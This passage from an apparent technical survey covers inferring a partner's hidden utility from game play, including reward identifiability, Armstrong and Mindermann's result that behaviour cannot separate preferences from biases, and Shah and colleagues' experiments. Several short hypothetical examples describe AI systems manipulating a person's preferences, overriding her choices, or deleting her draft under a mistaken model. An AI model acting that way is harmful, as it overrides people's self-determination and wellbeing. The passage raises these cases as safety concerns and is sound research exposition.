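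If we see both hunters choose the stag, we learn only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. We don't learn what either would prefer if the other went after a hare, so the payoffs for that case can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit the observation.

| | Both hunt the stag | They split up | Both hunt the hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 3 each | 0 each | 1 each |
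| **First alternative** | 2 each | 0 each | −1 each |
| **Second alternative** | 2 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter | −10 each |

In the first alternative, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. An AI that planned with this table would count on its partner to hunt the stag even if the partner expected the AI to hunt the hare. In the original game, a partner with that expectation would hunt the hare.

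The second alternative adds two equilibria in which the hunters split up. These equilibria depend on an exact tie, because a hunter whose partner chooses the stag gets 2 points from either choice. If a lone hare were worth 1.9 points instead, they would disappear. The first alternative is the more serious problem because small changes to its payoffs make no difference.

Freihaut and Ramponi first consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game. But we usually see just one equilibrium, and computing even one can be intractable in a large game. They therefore turn to noisy players, who sometimes try each action, which reveals something about every column of the table.

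In their example, the hunters share the same payoffs but differ in noise, with α = 2 for the first and α = 1 for the second. The first chooses the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be the advantage of the stag when the other hunter also chooses it, and y the advantage of the hare when the other chooses the hare. Noisy rationality gives one equation for each hunter:

0.89x − 0.11y = 2 ln(78/22)
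0.78x − 0.22y = ln(89/11)

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the original game, and it rules out both alternatives. But we needed two equations, and we had two only because the hunters had the same payoffs. In a hidden-utility game, the person's utility may differ from the AI's reward, so we can infer it only from her own behaviour, which gives us one equation for two unknowns.

The same limit holds in longer games. Let a be the person's action and b the AI's. From the person's policy π_w, we can learn only an average over what the AI does:

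Σ π_a(b | s) R_w(s, a, b) = α log π_w(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

where the sum runs over the AI's actions. Liking tomatoes and liking to differ give the same average when the AI always brings onions. Assuming that rewards are *separable* would decide between them. A separable reward is the sum of one part that depends on the person's action and another that depends on the AI's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It would also settle the kitchen example, but only by ruling out in advance that anyone likes to differ.

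Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to leave the game with a single equilibrium, which works only if there is enough noise. In the reduced kitchen, two noisily rational players who both want points have a single equilibrium when α is above 8.75. At α = 1, they have at least two equilibria, one in which both nearly always use onions and another in which both nearly always use tomatoes. Knowing both players' utilities would then not be enough to predict which equilibrium they would reach.

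### How much observation is enough?

So far, we have assumed that we know the policies exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also work out how many observations are enough to estimate the feasible rewards of two noisy players. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number is proportional to

γ² R_max² |S| |A| |B| / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴ )

where A and B are the two players' sets of actions, ε is the error we will accept and Δ is a lower limit on how often players take each action. In Overcooked, |A||B| is 36, and a third cook would raise the product to 216. The other factors matter far more. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 100 million, and so is 1/Δ⁴ if the players take their rarest action 1% of the time.

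This many observations is enough for one simple sampling method, and a better method might need far fewer. However, the simple method requires putting the players in any state and trying any pair of actions there, which nobody can do with people. The factor |A||B| comes from learning how the game responds to each pair of actions, which we could skip in Overcooked because we already know the rules. For one-shot games between perfectly rational players, Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to (n + log(1/δ))/ε², where n is the number of actions each player has and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This limit assumes that players take each action either never or at least a certain fraction of the time, which avoids the "once in a million" problem.

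### A second kitchen

Observing a partner in a second environment can remove some ambiguities that more data from the first can't. Cao and colleagues show that two different environments are usually enough if the partner has the same utility in both. Each environment has its own unknown V, so there are two unknowns for each state. But each action must have the same reward in both environments, which gives six equations for each state in a game with six actions. If the environments differ enough, the equations either fix the utility up to a constant or have no solution, in which case no single utility explains both sets of behaviour.

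Small differences between the two environments are not much use in practice, because a slight error in the estimated policies can then produce a large error in the estimated utility.

A change in the discount factor can also be enough. An experimenter can't directly change how much a cook cares about the future, but could make the game more likely to end at each step. Kleine Büning and colleagues note that discounting by γ is equivalent to playing a game that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step.

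Games with a time limit offer a third source of evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that a player's behaviour in one such game can identify her utility up to a constant if the utility doesn't depend on the time left and we know what the final state is worth to her. She must also be able to reach every state, and her actions must vary enough in how they divide her time among the states. Her policy changes as time runs out, and these changes show how much of her earlier behaviour was aimed at the future.

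All three changes separate the two explanations of the cook who takes tomatoes and puts them in the pot.

| Share of tomatoes she picks up | She values picking them up | She values putting them in the pot |
|---|---|---|
| **Original kitchen** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pot no longer accepts tomatoes** | 80% | 50% |
| **Discount factor of 0.5** | 80% | 67% |
| **Last step before time runs out** | 80% | 50% |

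Overcooked has a time limit, so the choice in the last row can arise without a special experiment. But it arises at most once per game, and only if the cook's hands are empty at the end.

### A second AI

In a game, the AI can change the person's environment just by playing differently. Kleine Büning and colleagues study this in a cooperative game where the person knows the shared reward and the AI does not. The AI announces its policy before each game, and the person responds. In their maze, the AI can unlock two doors at a time while its partner steers a cart towards three hidden rewards. Each AI policy gives the partner a different maze to solve.

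They prove that if the partner responds perfectly and the AI can create any environment, a single well-chosen policy is enough to reveal the reward up to its scale and a constant. They acknowledge that being able to create any environment is a very strong assumption. In simulations with noisy partners, the AI's estimate improved when the AI kept watching the partner in the same maze, but improved much more when the AI varied the maze.

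A person in a hidden-utility game doesn't share the AI's reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) lets the two players' rewards differ in any way, whereas much of the work on inference through interaction assumes they are identical or exactly opposed. Bergerault and colleagues also allow the follower to have separate interests, and their method chooses the leader's policies by how much the follower's responses will reveal. Over K rounds, the leader's expected loss from what it still doesn't know shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. They prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

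They tested the method on a simulated wildlife reserve, where a ranger chooses patrols and a poacher responds. In most comparisons, it matched or beat the alternatives, including methods that started with data from an equilibrium. But the guarantee requires the leader to begin with a set of exploratory policies, and the number of exploratory rounds can grow exponentially as the follower becomes less noisy. A less noisy follower rarely takes the actions she favours less, so the leader takes longer to learn how she values them.

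In the reduced kitchen, her play beside two AIs, an onion AI and a tomato AI, is enough to determine how she will respond to any mixture of their policies. The earlier test worked the same way with three AIs. We still can't tell whether she is happier overall when the AI brings onions, but this has no effect on her choices in a one-shot game.

This approach does not yet extend to games like Overcooked. Bergerault and colleagues' theory covers only one-shot games, and they describe longer games as an open problem. The theory also assumes that the follower knows the leader's policy, whereas a person who meets a new AI has to learn how it plays.

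### A partner who never changes

These methods learn from how the person's behaviour changes. The non-adaptive partner of Lemma 5.1 follows the same policy π whoever the other player is, so changing the AI does not change her behaviour.

We can work out what Cao and colleagues' result would tell us about her. Suppose her utility depends on the state and her own action, and that we watch her with two AIs. Let V₁ and V₂ be the value functions with the first and second AI, and E₁ and E₂ the averages over the next state. The general formula must give the same utility in both cases:

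α log π(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ E₁[ V₁(s′) | s, a ] = α log π(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ E₂[ V₂(s′) | s, a ]

The logarithms cancel. Cao and colleagues call the two environments different enough if the equation that remains can hold only when V₁ or V₂ is constant. If V₁ is constant, the terms that contain it add up to a constant, and the same is true of V₂. In either case,

R_w(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + constant

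The experiment has identified the partner's utility, but it is only the log utility from the lemma's proof, under which she has nothing to plan for.

If we also let her utility depend on the AI's action, even this answer is no longer unique. As the proof of the lemma showed, V can then enter her utility in a way that cancels for any AI, so we can't determine V however many different AIs we pair her with. All these utilities predict that she will follow π with every AI. We therefore don't need to choose between them to predict how she will act with a new partner, but they can still give different predictions for a new kitchen.

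The model's assumptions that a person has a hidden utility and that she is non-adaptive are in tension. A person with a hidden utility plays a best response to the AI, so in general she should change her policy when the AI changes. A non-adaptive person never changes her policy, so she can satisfy both assumptions only if the same policy is her best response to every AI.

Someone who loves tomato soup may also cook the same way beside every AI because she ignores it. The calculation above would wrongly imply that she has no plans, because it assumes that she responds to each AI as well as her noise allows. Changing the kitchen would reveal more about her than changing her partner. If she loves the soup, she should lose interest in tomatoes once they can no longer go in the pot.

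### When the ambiguity matters

We don't always need to know which utility is the right one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to our question, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for that purpose.

Predicting what the cook will do in the same kitchen beside the same AI passes this test, because every candidate utility reproduces her policy. Skalse and colleagues show that computing an optimal policy for the same environment also passes. All the candidates lead to the same actions when we work out how she would play without mistakes.

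Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) also tolerates the ambiguity, because it freezes each simulated partner before training the cooperator. In the example above, a partner trained to like tomatoes and one trained to like differing from its teammate learn the same policy beside an onion AI. Once frozen, both keep using tomatoes 80% of the time even if the cooperator switches to tomatoes, so the cooperator cannot tell them apart. But a real person who likes to differ would respond to the switch, so the second partner is a poor model of her.

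Using an inferred utility in a changed environment usually fails the test. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which allows more ambiguity. Suppose a cook reaches for a tomato and the AI gets there first half the time. She may value getting the tomato at 2 and missing it at 0, or value reaching for it at 1 whether or not she gets it. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the AI leaves the tomatoes alone, reaching is worth 2 on the first account and still 1 on the second.

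Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be as large as we like. Wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, we can find a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has any average value we choose in the new environment. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Without that dependence, the candidate rewards are more limited, but the free function V can still lead to wrong predictions, as it did when the pot stopped accepting tomatoes.

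We can also reduce the ambiguity by asking the person. Skalse and colleagues consider someone who compares pairs of short clips and is more likely to choose the better one when the difference is large. With unlimited comparisons, her answers determine the reward of every event that can happen in the game. For example, we could show our cook two clips, one ending as she picks up a tomato and the other as she picks up an onion. She will tend to choose the first if she values picking up tomatoes, but will choose each equally often if she values only putting them in the pot.

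The clips have to be short. If she compares only complete games, much of the freedom in V remains, because a reward for picking up the tomato and a reward for putting it in the pot give nearly the same total by the end. The result also depends on her errors following the assumed formula exactly. If she made no errors, her answers would show which clip she prefers but not by how much.

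## Does behaviour reveal the utility of a partner who may choose badly?

A partner in a cooking game may forget what is in the pot, plan only a few steps ahead or believe something false about the scoring. If we don't know which of these she does, we have to infer from her play both what she wants and how she turns that into actions (her planner). Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, but they prove only part of that argument.

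### Planners and compatible pairs

A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). It describes all of a person's rationality and biases. Noisy rationality with α = 1 is one planner, and a habit of looking only two steps ahead is another. A planner p and a reward function R form a *compatible pair* for a policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching her longer would add nothing. Their policies are deterministic, but they note that the same setting can represent players who remember the past or use pseudo-random numbers, for instance by including the whole history in the state.

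Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. A cook who fetches tomatoes all day could therefore love tomatoes, hate them or care only about clean counters. The theorem finds a planner for any given policy and utility, whereas Lemma 5.1 assumed noisy rationality and found a utility for every policy.

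Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. We need a further assumption to infer what would be good for the cook from what she does.

### Three degenerate pairs

Some compatible pairs are easy to build from the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the cook |
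|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent:** follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, so she makes no mistakes |
| **Greedy:** takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, so she makes no mistakes |
| **Anti-greedy:** takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | She wants to do anything else, so every move is a mistake |

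The first two rewards appeared in the proof of Lemma 5.1, where they were harmless because the utility only had to reproduce the partner's behaviour, but they are useless to an AI meant to help her. If the AI accepted the first pair, it would have no reason to do anything for her. With the second, it would preserve all her habits, including her mistakes, and with the third, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

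### A cook who takes tomatoes 80% of the time

The degenerate pairs look contrived, but a sensible explanation of a policy also has an opposite that fits the same policy. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward R to the policy that p produces for −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if (p, R) is compatible with a policy, (−p, −R) is too.

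With α = 1, two explanations both predict that the 80/20 cook takes tomatoes 80% of the time. In the sensible one, she values tomatoes 1.39 more than onions and chooses fairly well. In the reversed one, she values tomatoes 1.39 less than onions and chooses badly, with probabilities proportional to exp(−value/α).

A second kitchen doesn't help here, although it resolved some of the ambiguity when we knew the planner. If the pot stops accepting tomatoes, the choice probability drops from 80% to 50% both for a cook who valued putting them in the pot and for one who disliked it and chose badly. The dislike and the bad choosing cancel out in every kitchen and with every AI partner. Every observation is equally probable under both explanations, so the evidence never changes the odds between them.

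But they call for opposite kinds of help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cook gets 1 point of satisfaction from using the ingredient she prefers and 0 from using the other, and that her partner chooses which one to hand her.

| | She likes tomatoes | She dislikes tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses for herself** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Partner always hands her a tomato** | 1 | 0 |
| **Partner always hands her an onion** | 0 | 1 |
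| **Partner tosses a coin** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If she likes tomatoes, a helpful partner should bring them to her, which prevents her occasional mistakes. If she dislikes them, it should bring onions, which helps her much more. Leaving her alone isn't safe either, since she loses 0.8 if she is the one who chooses badly. No option guarantees a loss below 0.5, which is half the most she could lose.

This is an instance of a general bound on *regret*, the amount by which a policy's total reward falls short of the best possible total. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the bound for an agent that sees a possibly distorted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an agent that sees only a person's behaviour. If the person's reward could be anything, whatever the agent does, some reward gives it at least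 half the largest regret that any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m, so that the largest possible regret is M − m. An agent that earns v under R has a regret of M − v. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the agent earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

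*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the share of attainable reward that an agent loses. In its example, the agent moves between two states, and only one of them has value under the true reward function. If the agent doesn't know which one, the best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward.

These worst cases give equal weight to a cook who reliably works against her own wishes and one who likes tomatoes. Most people would dismiss the first possibility. One justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

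### Why simplicity does not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A list of a million tomatoes has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it, but printing a list of a million random items takes a program about as long as the list. A common way to convert complexity into probability is to halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

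Their argument has two steps. First, a program that produces any compatible pair can also produce the policy with a short addition that applies the planner to the reward. Second, a program that produces the policy can produce a degenerate pair with another short addition. So no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than the degenerate pairs.

The lengths depend on the programming language. A language is *c-reasonable* if these conversions, and the double sign change, each add at most c bits. If the shortest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 20, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,020 bits, and the lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most 20 bits. Both results are proved for every c-reasonable language.

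They argue only informally that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c. For example, most standard languages can express the greedy planner with a loop over the actions and a comparison. They admit that someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. They also admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

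Even a small c allows large odds, since a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as the other. But between a pair and its reverse, that difference could come from a detail unrelated to the cook, such as whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum than for finding a minimum.

When we apply Occam's razor, the choice of language usually matters less as evidence accumulates, because wrong theories make wrong predictions. But compatible pairs all make the same predictions, so more evidence doesn't reduce the effect of that choice. We would already need to know the right answer to choose a language that gives it.

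Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The greedy planner is slow because it checks the policy once for each action, or six times per step in Overcooked, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time. The indifferent planner avoids the penalty by running the policy only once. The other two can avoid it if the planner is allowed to read the reward's program, detect that it contains the policy, and run the policy directly. Even without this shortcut, taking six times as many steps adds less than three bits under a measure that adds only the logarithm of the running time.

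Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

### Is the right explanation complicated?

These proofs don't rule out that the pair we would accept as the right one is the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, and give three arguments for this.

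One argument for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. An adequate planner has to specify how large this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the right pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the policy. The policy is complicated too, since it already specifies what the person would pay in each case.

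Their argument about human judgement addresses this better. A person's policy specifies what she does but not which of her actions are mistakes, and people disagree about that. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy leaves these judgements open, adding them takes extra bits.

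This may not be decisive, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might compute actions from something like wants and beliefs. That program would already contain the right pair, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include a program for the policy, would be slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. They call this indicative but not a proof, because a short program can be very hard to find.

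*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers some support for the conjecture. In this theory, people complete patterns learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. The paper presents this as simpler than rational choice theory, which needs both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. If it is simpler, the simplest account of a cook might not include preferences. But the paper measures simplicity by the number of assumptions rather than by description length in bits, and the learned patterns would also need a long description.

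The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if the right explanation is the simplest one, the reversed pair is at most c bits longer.

### Perfect imitation is not enough

Christiano (2015) had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants using these, and he considers it wide open.

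He argues that a perfectly accurate model of an expert lets an AI do as well as the expert, but no better. To do better, which is the purpose of inferring goals, the AI has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard as errors, so the model of errors is the main part of the problem. Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but that doesn't show which behaviours are errors. An excellent model of the 80/20 cook will pick onions 20% of the time without showing whether the cook chose them by mistake.

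Christiano doubts that there is a principled answer to what a person without flaws would do. He thinks the most likely single answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't think they work for designing a city.

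Overcooked is a narrow domain for a player who wants points. If we know that a player wants to score, we can recognise an onion in a tomato soup as a mistake. In a hidden-utility model, we don't know this, so the onion might be a mistake or it might be what the player wanted.

### The assumptions people share

Yet people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out that we can infer what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails, and then step in to help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, since their theorem applies to human observers too. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly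 rational.

They use a hand of poker to show how much the inferred reward depends on such assumptions. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he does have them. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

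The poker example makes the reversed cook less absurd, because a false belief is enough to make her choose badly. She might hate the long walk to the tomatoes but make it anyway because she wrongly thinks that tomatoes score more. We could tell her the true scores and see whether she still makes the walk, just as we could watch Alice in a hand where she knows Bob's cards. But this could expose the cook's mistake only if we make the normative assumption that she acts sensibly on what she believes.

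Examining how Alice reaches her decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her that estimate her chances, one from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Anyone reading the programs could tell which Alice wants money. However, this assumes that the variables mean what their names suggest, and the contents of a brain aren't labelled.

In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong goes further and denies that a person's preferences are a fact about the world. He regards them as an interpretation, which people find natural because they all evolved similar machinery for empathy. A commenter, Veedrac, replied that we could use a temperature scale where larger numbers mean colder, but which of two objects is hotter would still be a fact. Likewise, Veedrac argued, a person really does like some experiences more than others,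 whatever sign we give the reward. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer still wouldn't attribute any particular preferences to us.

The theorem covers only what behaviour reveals, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Veedrac could be right that preferences are real if the evidence for them includes how experiences feel, but that evidence would have to come from something other than a record of play.

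Later work mostly accepts the result and looks for a good assumption to add. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power, and suggest that, unlike simplicity, it may avoid the problem. It would count against the reversed cook if she had to plan carefully to get what she doesn't want. It would still allow a cook who dislikes tomatoes but grabs them out of habit when rushed, though she should take fewer when she has time to think. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the same idea but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice, and they objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues use it more modestly, to say which kinds of mistakes are likely, but it is still a normative assumption.

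A weaker assumption is that people learn from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out which action the learner prefers in each state, but in general nothing else about its preferences. If a cook's share of tomatoes climbs towards 100% with practice, she must prefer them, though we couldn't tell by how much. This would rule out the reversed explanation, because a cook who disliked tomatoes would have learned to stop using them. The 80/20 cook never settles on one ingredient, so unless she is indifferent, her average regret doesn't shrink towards zero. An observer who assumes noisy rationality instead can bound the error in the whole inferred reward.

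We can also assume that we know the reward and infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's discounting, reward and beliefs together, but that a known reward makes it easier to identify the beliefs. Its example is a player who serves in a game and gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In Overcooked, the equivalent would be to assume that players want points, which is the assumption that hidden-utility models were meant to relax. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed assumption about the planner by learning from examples of behaviour with known rewards, but this works only if new people behave like the people in the examples.

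It's also possible that the 80/20 cook isn't making mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a fully rational person who is torn between two aims. When she has to choose, her choices can look like noisy choices from a single utility. The cook may like the taste of tomatoes but also want to save time, and have no settled way to weigh the two. In that case, a partner would be wrong to correct her when she chooses onions.

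### Predicting a partner and serving one

An AI that only has to predict its partner doesn't need to know which compatible pair is correct, because they all produce the same policy. The cooperator in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) is in this position. When it works with the 80/20 cook in the reduced kitchen, it scores more with tomatoes whether she loves or hates them.

Real observers see only part of a policy, so they must also predict what a person will do in unobserved situations. Favouring simpler programs can help with this, because the next game can show that a prediction was wrong. But however well a program predicts the cook, we can still divide it into a planner and a reward in any of the ways above. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts and manipulates people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, which he thinks wouldn't be a mistake.

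The result matters when the AI's own reward includes what its partner wants. Agents meant to be altruistic, like those that Villin and Dimitrakakis built from inferred rewards, depend on the inferred reward having the right sign. If the sign were wrong, an AI that predicted the cook better would work against her more effectively.

Such an AI can still be unsafe even if it gets the sign right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI that can also change how a person behaves may have a reason to do so. Suppose the cook's own choices are worth 10 to her. The AI could instead give her a craving to stand at the sink, which is worth 5 by her original wishes but 100 by the new ones (again, the numbers are invented). If the AI is 94% sure that only the original wishes count and gives the new ones a 6% chance, it expects 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 100 = 10.7 from manipulating her, so it prefers manipulating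 her to leaving her alone.

Even an AI that is certain of the cook's original wishes has a reason to control what she does if she pursues them badly, because it could satisfy them better. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework cannot yet represent self-determination. If the cook wants to make her own soup, mistakes included, her reward function would need to include that wish, and her behaviour alone can't show that it belongs there.

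## Can a person's biases be learned from data?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who places no restrictions on the planner. An observer who rules out some planners in advance may be able to learn the rest from data, and Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people. Assuming one particular bias instead is risky if the guess is wrong. Suppose an AI wrongly assumes that a student missed her deadline because she overvalues immediate pleasures. It might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

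### What the observer has to assume

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. If a cook looks only two steps ahead in one kitchen, she should do the same in another, so her play in each kitchen helps us interpret her play in the other. They consider this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. The assumption also isn't enough by itself to identify her biases, because the reversed planner, which seeks the lowest reward, is just as consistent across kitchens.

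To exclude the reversed planner, the observer must also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that her goals are known in some of the tasks. Shah and colleagues built a method on each assumption. Both methods use a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward for each square and returns the probability of each action. The network's design imitates value iteration, a standard planning procedure that repeatedly updates each square's value from those of its neighbours.

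The network is differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in its weights or in the rewards would change its predictions. We can therefore adjust either the weights or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network predicts what the person does.

If we know the rewards for some tasks, we first adjust the weights on those tasks. We then freeze the weights and, for each remaining task, look for the rewards that best predict the person's actions.

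Without known rewards, there are four steps:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, and calculate perfect play for them.
2. Train the network to imitate perfect play.
3. Freeze the network and use it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
4. Starting from there, adjust the weights and the rewards together.

The network can learn the person's biases only in the last step. Starting from perfect play is meant to keep it from learning the reversed planner.

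### Twelve simulated people

Each task was a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Simulated people could stay still or move in four directions, but sometimes slipped sideways. Of the six simulated people, one planned perfectly and five had biases. The myopic one never noticed distant rewards. The overconfident one took short routes past penalties because it underestimated the risk of slipping, while the underconfident one made long detours. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, so a small reward nearby could tempt them away from a larger one. The "naive" one did not foresee this and gave in, while the "sophisticated" one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. Shah and colleagues then added a noisy version of each, making twelve in total.

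Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one map, and the experiment was repeated with 10 random seeds. One method trained its planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The other method received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated examples of perfect play.

They scored each inferred reward by computing the optimal plan for it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that plan collected. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate only perfect play or only noisily rational play, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the person. The last two columns below show the average results for noise-free people and noisy people, respectively.

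| How the observer models the person | All 12 | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network, perfect play assumed** | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| **Network, noisy rationality assumed** | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| **Network, learned with known rewards** | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| **Network, learned without known rewards** | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| **Exact planner** | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions overall, but when people acted without noise, it did no better than assuming perfect play. Shah and colleagues suggest that the task was forgiving, because an observer who assumes perfect play can still identify the best square if a biased person eventually reaches it.

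With noisy people, the method with known rewards did better than assuming noisy rationality only because of the two hyperbolic discounters. It recovered almost 99% of the reward for them, while assuming noisy rationality recovered about 76%. Both approaches averaged 89% for the other four noisy people. So the benefit of learning was mostly that the observer didn't need to know in advance whether a person was noisy. Getting this wrong can matter a great deal, since assuming perfect play recovered only 8.5% of the reward for the person whose only flaw was noise.

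The exact planner in the last row performs value iteration directly instead of using a network to imitate it. For the person who planned perfectly, it recovered 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained with known rewards. The method without known rewards reached 88.5% in the full results. (The paper's text gives 86.2%, but the full results list that figure for a variant that adjusts the weights and the rewards in turn.) The networks therefore lost about ten percentage points even when there was no bias to learn. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this only for people who act without noise, because the exact planner, which they built to model perfect play, did very badly with most of the noisy ones.

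### Better prediction with worse preferences

Shah and colleagues also removed the first three steps of the method that does not use known rewards, so the network no longer started from perfect play. They tested how well each method predicted actions in new maps with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the person who planned perfectly.

| | Actions predicted | Reward recovered |
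|---|---|---|
| **Exact planner** | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| **Learned with known rewards** | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| **Learned from a start at perfect play** | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| **Learned without that start** | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that learned the most about what the person wanted was also the worst at predicting their actions, while the best predictor learned almost nothing about what they wanted. The exact planner scored low partly because several actions are often equally good, and it can't predict which one the person will take.

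The result in the last row has a cause other than ties. Training checks only whether the network predicts the right actions, so the inferred rewards can take on any meaning that fits the network's weights. A network that starts from perfect play already links high numbers to places worth reaching, and the rewards it infers tend to keep that meaning. Without this start, the network could learn to head for low numbers, or use the numbers as a code for something else. This freedom helps the network fit the person's actions, but it makes the rewards useless to a planner that interprets high numbers as high rewards.

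A recovery of 2.6% suggests that the inferred rewards had almost no connection with the true ones. If only their sign had been wrong, the planner would have gone to the worst squares. The figure and its margin of error are the same for all twelve people, so the inferred rewards may hardly have depended on their behaviour.

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe a simpler way that a model can predict well and still get preferences wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it makes small mistakes on two days, it predicts less accurately than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans add that having the right goal may not help a model predict the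 details of her work, since language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than those built around it.

### The cost of a wrong model

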